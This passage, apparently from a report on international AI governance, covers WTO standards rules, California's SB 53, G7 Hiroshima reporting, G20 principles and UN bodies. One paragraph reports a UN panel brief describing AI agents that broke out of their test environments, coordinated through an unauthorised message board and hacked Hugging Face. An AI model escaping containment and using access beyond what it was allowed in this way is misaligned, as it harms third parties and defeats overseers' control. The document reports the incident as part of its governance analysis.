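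The court did not abolish the copyright, require standards bodies to publish their texts for free, or open the meetings where experts write them.

### International standards in trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, binds all WTO members. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows an international standard and pursues one of the aims listed in the agreement, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade until someone shows otherwise. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but it benefits the government rather than the company.

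The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. It requires an international body to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and in 2000 the members agreed on six principles for writing international standards:

- transparency;
- openness;
- impartiality and consensus;
- effectiveness and relevance;
- coherence;
- attention to developing countries.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the first of these to defend how CEN and CENELEC write AI standards.

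In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness test in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels and rejected a standard from a group that countries could join only by invitation. ISO, IEC and the UN's ITU would probably pass the test, but the ten-member network of government AI institutes probably would not. The network's advice on testing may be better than anything ISO has published, but it would gain force in trade law only if an open body adopted it. The United States argues that bodies such as IEEE, whose members are engineers and companies, can qualify too. The EU has generally preferred ISO, IEC and ITU.

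### Peru's sardines

A dispute over tinned fish shows how much force the rule can have. A 1989 EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European waters. Peru exports a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food-standards body, had an international standard that allowed sellers to call the Pacific fish sardines if they added an identifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained to the WTO in 2001.

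The Appellate Body ruled in September 2002. It took the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The EU rule was a technical regulation, because it was compulsory and determined how sellers could name a product.
2. The duty to use international standards also applied to regulations older than the WTO itself, as long as they were still in force.
3. The Codex text was a relevant international standard, even if its drafters had not adopted it by consensus.
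4. The EU had not used the text as a basis, because its rule contradicted it.
5. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard would be effective and appropriate for the EU's aims, such as protecting consumers from confusion. It had done so, since consumers in most EU countries did not associate "sardines" with the European species alone.

The EU changed its regulation in 2003. A voluntary standard had in effect overridden a binding European law, but only because a treaty gave the standard legal force and another government was willing to sue.

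The fifth step matters most for AI. JTC 21, the European committee, departed from the international standard on AI management because that standard defined risk as risk to the company. A country that challenged this choice would have to show that the international standard could protect people's fundamental rights as EU law intends, which would be much harder than showing that shoppers can tell two species of fish apart.

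Existing evaluation standards would also leave governments a lot of freedom. ITU-T F.748.77 describes how to assess a foundation model but sets no pass mark, so a country could base a regulation on it and still choose a very strict threshold. The country would have more trouble justifying a test procedure that contradicted the standard.

Enforcement has weakened since the sardines case. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing. The EU and China have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals, but the United States has not.

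### A model sold as an online service

The agreement covers goods and explicitly excludes services. Suppose Alder, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, controls a household robot. A rule on how to test the robot is a rule about a product, so Article 2.4 applies. But most customers would use Alder over the internet, on the developer's computers, and pay by the month or by the amount of text, an arrangement that looks like a service.

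The WTO's separate agreement on services imposes a much weaker requirement. WTO members must take account of the international standards a country applies when judging whether its licensing rules or technical standards unfairly undermine its promises to open a market. This requirement has little effect on a country that has made no promise for the relevant kind of service.

A model that customers download and run themselves is harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether digital products delivered online are goods or services. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade in 2021, which suggests that it expected at least part of the Act to count as product regulation. No WTO ruling has addressed the question for AI. For now, the sardines precedent is strong for AI inside machines but weak for foundation models as people mostly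 use them.

### California and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer of frontier models to publish a framework, including a description of how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer may choose which standards to follow, but it must comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

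How much a standard binds a company under SB 53 thus depends on how the company words its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's approach to risk is "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's risk management framework, a commitment that would be difficult to violate. Its information security commitments are firmer, because it describes a programme aligned with four named ISO standards and supported by outside evaluations. It also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

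In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also think California needs stronger evaluation capacity and enough information about serious incidents. Without that capacity, officials could confirm that a company has a framework but could not judge whether its tests were any good.

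OpenAI uses the same document to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code. California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in EU law, so OpenAI calls the risks under either set of rules "systemic". Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules will spread worldwide in this way. On one view, developers can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full paperwork. On the other, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would cost too much. OpenAI's shared document gives the second view some support, but it is evidence only about paperwork and doesn't show how the company builds its models.

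At the federal level, the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, although they can begin with the companies' existing promises.

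A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under the Accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so falsely claiming in public to have met a commitment might be illegal. If one of the six companies wrote the new minimum standards into its framework under California's SB 53, it would have to comply with them, and the state could enforce them directly even though the federal government had left them voluntary.

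### Purchasing rules, insurance and negligence

Governments can also use their budgets to give a standard force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this "power of the purse", which includes purchasing rules and research grants, with the power to legislate. If a hospital authority buys only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard stays voluntary for everyone else, but a supplier that wants the sale has to comply, and the contract makes its promise to do so enforceable. A 1996 law makes the American federal government a large potential user of finished standards, because agencies have to use those from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this is impractical or illegal.

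An insurer can refuse cover or charge more if a company ignores a standard. For this reason, American fire insurers helped write the first national rules for sprinklers in the 1890s. They knew from records of many fires which precautions worked. Insurers of foundation models have few comparable losses to learn from, so a discount for a certificate of compliance may at first be little more than a guess.

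In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do. Suppose criminals use the AI model Alder to attack a hospital, and the hospital's lawyers find that the developer never read the transcripts of its safety tests, although the network of government institutes recommends doing so. The network has no authority over the developer, but its advice could help the hospital win a negligence suit.

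Following an industry's usual practice is not a complete defence to a negligence claim. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. An AI developer could likewise be held liable despite meeting its industry's standard, if the industry had kept that standard weak.

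### Value choices in private committees

The more legal force a standard has, the more it matters who wrote it. Standards bodies are not elected or accountable to the public as legislators are. To address this, the EU has legislators make the political choices and leaves only the technical details to committees.

Goodman argues that this division doesn't hold for AI. Most product law deals with physical injury, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. For example, the draft Act he examined required training data to be sufficiently representative. To find out whether a medical system works equally well for a minority group, a company may need more of that group's health records. Somebody has to decide how representative the data must be and how much loss of privacy is acceptable in return, because no measurement can settle either question.

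Critics often fear that private committees will make such choices. Goodman expects the committees to avoid them by producing standards without clear criteria, leaving each company to decide. In either case, no one whom voters can remove makes the decision. He suggests working out the answers in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. The sandboxes are also late, since the 2026 amendments give national authorities until August 2027 to have one running.

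*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) argues that governments keep considerable control after they delegate standard-setting. It compares the EU's dealings with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO-IEC, using documents, observation and ten research interviews. The Commission has hard means of control over the European bodies, because it grants their authority to write harmonised standards and can withhold it. With ISO and IEC, it relies more on softer means such as persuasion, funding, endorsement or public criticism. The Commission acknowledges that it has intervened in exceptional ways on AI standards, with officials joining working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

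Most of the people Hennessy and Mügge interviewed would talk freely only off the record, so readers can't check every claim. But publicly known events support their main point. The Commission declined to send ETSI its request for AI standards, and it rejected the international management standard for part of the Act. Goodman himself notes that the Commission often refuses to cite finished standards.

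This answers the charge that committees legislate unchecked, but not the complaint about value choices. When a Commission official settles a question about discrimination in a closed working group, an unelected civil servant makes the choice instead of a private expert. Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, but only after the drafters have finished. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that frequent intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standard-setting. Companies and foreign governments accept these standards partly because they regard them as technical, and may stop if they come to see them as EU policy.

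Most countries have much less control than the EU. A government that has no expert taking part when ISO and IEC write an AI standard may later have to base its own product rules on that standard, or be ready to defend any departures from it before the WTO.

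## How the G7 and G20 use codes of conduct and company reporting

The G7 and G20 cannot pass laws and have no permanent staff. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. The larger G20 also includes China, India, Brazil and Russia. Both groups' work on AI builds on principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. The G7 then wrote a code of conduct for developers and had the OECD collect companies' reports on how they follow it. The G20 has done little beyond endorsing the principles.

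### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. That October it produced a set of guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. The code lists 11 voluntary actions (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

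The G7 had no way to tell whether anyone followed the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, G7 ministers committed in the March 2024 Trento Declaration to monitoring it, and the G7 then asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to companies in February 2025. It launched a revised version on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris.

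A company can ignore the code, or follow it without reporting. A company that reports must attest that its answers are accurate. But under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff do not verify the answers and check only that the company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD may remove a company from its public list if the company's conduct does not match its report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the mismatch.

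Abbott and colleagues rated the G7 low on obligation, precision and delegation. The code and questionnaire have made its expectations on AI somewhat more precise. They have hardly changed obligation or delegation, because the OECD cannot rule on what the code means or whether a company has broken it.

### What the code says about testing, monitoring and standards

Under the code, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during a system's use, through a mix of internal and independent outside tests such as red teaming (action 1). After release, they should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse (action 2). They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, including the results of safety evaluations (action 3). Action 10 encourages them to help develop international technical standards and to use them where appropriate, including when they design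 their own tests.

The code does not specify a test, a score or a testing schedule. Developers can say they carry out action 1 whether they spend a weekend or six months on red teaming. The G7 left such details to standards bodies, whose documents seldom set pass marks. A developer could therefore follow both the code and the standards without having to meet any limit on how dangerous a model may be.

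The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* turned the code's 11 actions into 39 questions, nearly all open-ended. For example, it asked companies how they test whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage", and whether they use or help write international standards for assessing risk.

### Four companies answer the same questions

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. The table compares their answers on evaluation. The page counts come from an appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

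| | Anthropic (2025) | Google (2025) | Microsoft (2025) | OpenAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of report | 10 pages | 28 pages | 60 pages | 30 pages |
| Testing before release | Refers readers to its website | Evaluations and red teaming; "early warning" tests for dangerous abilities | Manual and automated red teaming, then automated measurement | Human and automated red teaming |
| Outside testers | Refers readers to its website | Domain experts and a government body, for Gemini 1.5 | Specialists in particular risks | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research; over 100 red teamers for GPT-4o |
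| Limits of its metrics | Refers readers to its website | Says its approach evolves | Valid methods are "nascent"; many benchmarks translate poorly to real use | Some risks resist measurement; scores may need rechecking |
| Uses incident reports to find risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Readers can compare the dangers each company tests for. OpenAI and Microsoft list help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to act on its own. Google also lists cyberattacks, along with persuasion, harm to children, and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

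The companies' risk levels are harder to compare because each company decides for itself what counts as high. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with a "High" capability score, while Microsoft requires further review and mitigation before it releases a model with "high" risk. The same model might be rated high at one company and medium at the other.

Readers cannot compare the four companies' test results, because none of the companies gives a score or an error rate in its answers on evaluation. They also leave out most of the test set-up, such as computing budgets and numbers of attempts. Google does say that some of its outside testers worked full-time and others one or two days a week.

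Only the question about incident reports had fixed answer choices (yes or no), and the four answers to it may not mean the same thing. In a comment on its "yes", Google describes its incident response and an information-sharing agreement with other developers, but also the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its products.

Anthropic may test as much as the other companies despite its short answers, since the pages it links to may describe its work at length. But the company can change those pages at any time, so a reader in 2027 who wants to know what Anthropic was doing in April 2025 may find newer text there.

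### How informative the first reports were

Bogen and colleagues studied all 24 reports companies had filed by late November 2025. They also surveyed 110 people and interviewed some who had designed or used the framework. Most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety evaluations but rarely gave figures showing whether the evaluations worked, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

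The reports differed in scope. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, despite having the resources to give more, because they prefer to manage disclosure through their own documents.

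The reporting form caused part of the problem. Many questions covered whether a company did something but not how, so companies could reply only that they had a privacy policy. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also attributes some of the wide variation between reports to the form's lack of structure.

Several participants told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives, according to its *G7 AI transparency reporting*. This is plausible, particularly for a small company that had never written its procedures down. But the companies are describing their own experience, and better communication between departments does not necessarily make a model safer.

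Bogen and colleagues sent out their survey through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so it does not represent any wider group. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, one of the two organisations behind the study, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These limits do not affect the main finding much, because anyone can read the reports and see how few numbers they contain.

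Participants strongly object to any ranking of the reports, saying that a company that admitted a weakness would fall below one that hid it. That is a real danger as long as nobody checks the answers. But if readers can't tell a good report from a poor one, a careful company gains little from reporting. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose gaps in their practices. They recommend stating which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when, and with what findings. Companies would then gain less by hiding a weakness, and a ranking would be less unfair.

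### What the 2026 version changed

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces many of the earlier open questions with checkboxes. Companies choose from 17 practices for finding risks before and after release, including outside red teaming, public benchmarks and automated monitoring. They also state whether any national AI safety or security institute took part. The framework labels which questions are for model developers, application developers and deployers.

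Researchers can now count how many companies use outside red teamers, which they could hardly do from 60 pages of prose. But the tick box does not measure effort, so a company that hired two consultants for an afternoon would give the same answer as one that gave twenty specialists access for three months.

The new written questions are more probing, and companies have to explain how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", who may approve a release, and what evidence that person needs. If a company answered fully, an outsider could later ask whether it had followed its own rule. The form also lists standards a company may use or contribute to, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework, so the answers could show which standards are spreading.

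### Who reports and who does not

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version, compared with 25 in the first round. The 35 included reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and probably Google, as well as from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

Ten of the 35 came from France, which had none in the first round. Japan, where the process began, had the most in the first round, with nine. A government that champions the framework can apparently persuade companies at home to take part. But the pattern also suggests that participation depends on the host government's attention, which may shift to other issues when its presidency ends.

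Many organisations that pledged to report have not done so. At the launch in May, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had done so six months later. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had pledged but not reported. Nine organisations from the first round had not filed again after more than a year, although the pilot rules call for a yearly report.

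Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, have not reported in either round. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were not eligible to report. Under the rules that Bogen and colleagues describe, an organisation has to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. The rules also excluded organisations from 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had joined the G7's own group of supporters.

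### The G20's principles of 2019

The G20, which includes China, has a much shorter text. In May 2019 the OECD adopted a recommendation with five principles for trustworthy AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. A month later, G20 leaders in Osaka welcomed "non-binding G20 AI Principles, drawn from" that recommendation. China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD, therefore endorsed the same five principles as the United States.

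The OECD's text also advised governments to promote global technical standards that a wide range of interested groups agree on. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the advice to governments, including the passage on standards.

Later G20 presidencies mostly turned to other subjects. At New Delhi in 2023, the leaders said they would aim for a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. South Africa's 2025 presidency set up a task force on AI, data governance and sustainable development, and concentrated on getting computing power, skills and suitable data to African countries. These are reasonable priorities for countries with few developers, but they have little to do with testing models. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit that November.

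The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, said it would return the group to its core mission of economic growth, and did not invite South Africa. Its three themes were fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. It scheduled the leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December 2026 in Miami. With these priorities, it might back voluntary standards that help American companies sell abroad, but it is unlikely to propose that governments require AI models to be tested before release.

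### Why the G20 has produced less

The G20's size and lack of staff only partly explain its modest output on AI, because it has overcome the same limits in other fields. In 2013 it backed an OECD project against tax avoidance by multinational companies. The project began with voluntary recommendations and led to a treaty that more than 60 governments signed in 2017, though the United States did not. The G20 could have given the OECD a similar task on AI.

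The governments wanted the tax project because avoidance was costing most of them revenue. Their interests are further apart on foundation models, and a G20 agreement would need every member's consent. The United States and China have most of the leading developers and regard each other as rivals, while many other members worry more about gaining access to AI than about restraining it.

Countries with very different rules might still agree on the narrower question of how to test AI models. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 guest post for the OECD, the consultant Lee Tiedrich argues that such countries increasingly agree that current evaluations are inadequate. Better test methods would help both a Chinese regulator and an American customer. Sharing methods for testing cyberattack skills would be harder, because the Chinese and American governments might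 each learn something about the other's abilities.

### First step, preference or last resort

Reuters reported in October 2023 that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, had called the G7 code a bridge until regulation was in place. Similarly, according to its preamble, organisations should follow the code's actions while governments develop more lasting or detailed rules. The EU has since brought into force binding rules on foundation models, and its companies can use one set of records for both the code and those rules.

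The other members had not promised to follow the voluntary code with binding rules. At Hiroshima the leaders accepted that policy instruments for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members", which let Japan and the United States keep to lighter methods at home. For them the code was more a preference than a temporary step. The 2026 version has not moved the G7 towards binding rules either. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said at its launch that sharing practices "will contribute to the adoption of AI across industries" (OECD, 2026). That is a commercial reason for companies to report, and it would apply even if no government planned to regulate them.

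The G7 could have agreed on some kind of treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But that convention imposes only general duties and sets no tests for foundation models. A treaty requiring governments to stop a dangerous release would have been much harder to agree on, and has probably been impossible since the US administration changed in January 2025.

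The G20's leaders called their AI principles non-binding from the start, and the group never reached the point of choosing between a code and a treaty. The United States, which now chairs the G20, opposes binding global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

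## How the United Nations uses standards, dialogue and scientific assessment

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, unlike the G7 and G20, and its members increasingly discuss AI. At the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

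Little of the UN's work on AI is legally binding. The General Assembly can instruct UN staff, but its resolutions are only recommendations to governments. The Security Council can bind every member state if none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes the decision. It used this power in 2004 to require all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but it has not used it on AI.

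| Body or text | What it produces | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | Political commitments by governments | Nothing enforceable |
| Scientific Panel on AI | A yearly report and shorter briefs | Nothing; it has no right to see companies' records |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Meetings and a summary by the co-chairs | Nothing |
| ITU, ISO and IEC | Standards and a shared database of them | Nothing, unless a law, contract or trade rule gives a standard force |
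| Security Council | Briefings, and resolutions if it chooses | Action by all member states, unless a permanent member vetoes it |

### One sentence on standards

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact's direct request on AI standards is one sentence calling on standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Governments specified no test or deadline. They could ask standards bodies such as ISO and IEC to do this work but could not require it, because these bodies are not UN agencies.

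An expert group advising the UN secretary-general had published more detailed proposals a few days earlier, in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The group called for a standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI, and to identify gaps. It also considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not recommend one yet. It thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

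K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a research programme funded by the British government, argues that non-binding texts also attract more countries because they have no built-in penalty for ignoring them. Its main example is a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. K4DD counts the recommendation among the most "theoretically effective" instruments because it applies to all 194 UNESCO member states. But a government that intends to ignore a text has no reason not to adopt it, so a long list of adopters is weak evidence of what any of them will do.

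### The panel and the dialogue

The Compact's firmest decisions on AI were to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, in a resolution it passed without a vote. They cover only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write one summary report a year, which is meant to inform policymakers without telling them what to do. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote.

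The panel also publishes short briefs. One from September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models. Most governments have no AI institute, and a brief like this gives them an account of the incident from someone other than the developer. However, the panel can't make a company hand over its logs, so it might have had nothing to review if OpenAI had kept the break-in secret.

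The model for a scientific assessment body is the UN's climate panel, which published its first assessment in 1990. Governments signed a climate treaty two years later. The assessment helped bring about the treaty, but governments already wanted to negotiate one.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside ITU's yearly AI conference, and the second for New York in 2027. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, and the co-chairs summarize the discussion. Governments do not have to agree with the summary. After the New York meeting, the co-chairs are meant to look for common understandings that governments can use when they review the Compact.

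### What ITU, ISO and IEC do together

ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has worked with ISO and IEC on the Compact's request, and in July 2025 they launched a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and other technical publications. It resembles the register that the secretary-general's advisers had proposed. Regulators can use it to find out whether a standard exists for testing chatbots, for example, but it does not assess the standards' quality or show which of two conflicting standards to use.

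The three organisations held a summit in Seoul in December 2025 and issued a joint statement with four commitments:

- to take account of AI's effects on society, as well as technical matters, when writing standards;
- to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other;
- to bring in a wider range of participants;
- to work with governments and companies on training and skills.

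The first three promises respond to familiar complaints about standards committees, such as the small number of participants from civil society. But the promises concern the organisations' own conduct. The organisations did not agree on a test method or a limit for any model, and they did not change their voting rules.

### The call for control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York, a group led by Norway and Finland published a joint statement on the most capable AI models. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

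The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. The United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were also absent from the launch list. The UK's absence is a little surprising, since it coordinates the international network of AI institutes.

News reports disagreed about how much the leaders had asked for. According to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, they urged "binding safety measures", but their statement doesn't use the words "binding" or "treaty". It makes three requests, each to a different audience.

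The signatories say companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". AFP's word "binding" presumably comes from this sentence. But testing becomes legally mandatory when a government passes a law, and none of the signatories promised to pass one. A company could fairly read the sentence as a request to adopt a strict internal rule.

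Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

In their call, the leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would go well beyond the Compact, although the leaders asked states only to explore it. Existing standards seldom define such thresholds, so someone would have to, and verification would be harder still. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can visit a country's nuclear sites because that country has signed an agreement letting them in. AI inspectors would need something similar from the governments where developers keep their models, and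 the two most important of those governments had not signed the call.

### Four briefings to the Security Council

Two days later France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and from three company executives. The table is based on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), except for Bengio's call for licensing, which comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

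| Speaker | Shared standards and reporting | Firmer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them | Licensing of the most capable AI; agreements promoting AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast incident reporting | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Global standards for testing misuse and loss of control; notice of major incidents | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; verification of commitments |
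| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |

Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio, and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. He wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). But he and Bengio disagreed sharply on licensing. A proposal OpenAI had published two days before the meeting said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", as quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law.

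"Verify compliance" is therefore a rather modest aim. Suppose Alder, the imaginary model from earlier examples, fails a test written to such a standard. Other countries could learn about the failure and compare it with other models' results. But only the law in the developer's home country would determine whether it could still release Alder, and the United States has no federal law requiring developers to pass such a test.

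OpenAI's proposal is more specific about what to measure than most UN texts. It would cover how much of a company's research AI systems carry out without people, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to grade incidents by severity. The US government's AI standards centre and national industry bodies would do much of the work, building on the existing AI institutes, and the UN would not be in charge.

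Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would partly repeat existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans its members from developing such weapons by any means. The convention has no system for checking whether they comply, so his proposal on verification might add more than the ban would.

The meeting was a briefing, with speeches but no decision. Michael Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking that position while the United States is sure to refuse, so it is weak evidence that China would let foreign inspectors examine its models.

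The United States objects to worldwide rules, but apparently not to every agreement. Before the Council met, Washington was already exploring a hotline with China on AI, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents among the main developments of that week. The two governments can negotiate such a deal without involving the other 191 UN members.

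### A stronger promise from fewer countries

France followed the Council meeting with a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI) and four civil-society groups. Google, Meta and the American, British and Chinese governments did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites both the Council meeting and the September call, though it is not a UN document.

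The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, supported by common technical standards. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository, which might hold benchmarking tools and instructions for red teaming. If they do, outsiders could compare results across companies, which the G7's reports do not allow.

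They also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This language is firmer than anything in the September call, but how much it requires depends on where a company works. The EU has binding duties for developers, so Mistral has promised to do what the law already requires. An American company has promised to comply with whatever standards its government recognises, which for now are mostly voluntary guidance.

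Companies can sign a declaration alongside governments, which they cannot do with a treaty. OpenAI's signature may matter more than that of a country with no AI developers, but nobody can enforce the declaration against OpenAI.

### Who sets the agenda

*Governing AI for Humanity* looked at seven international initiatives on AI outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them, and that only seven took part in all. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. The absence of 118 countries from every initiative is therefore a better argument for working through the UN.

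A country can have a seat there and still lack the means to run a test. For many developing countries, the more urgent problem is the lack of computers, data and trained staff. China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on this problem in July 2024, four months after an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and both passed without a vote. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries build this capacity. The signatories of the September call, who include Kenya and South Africa but no Latin American country, share this concern. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

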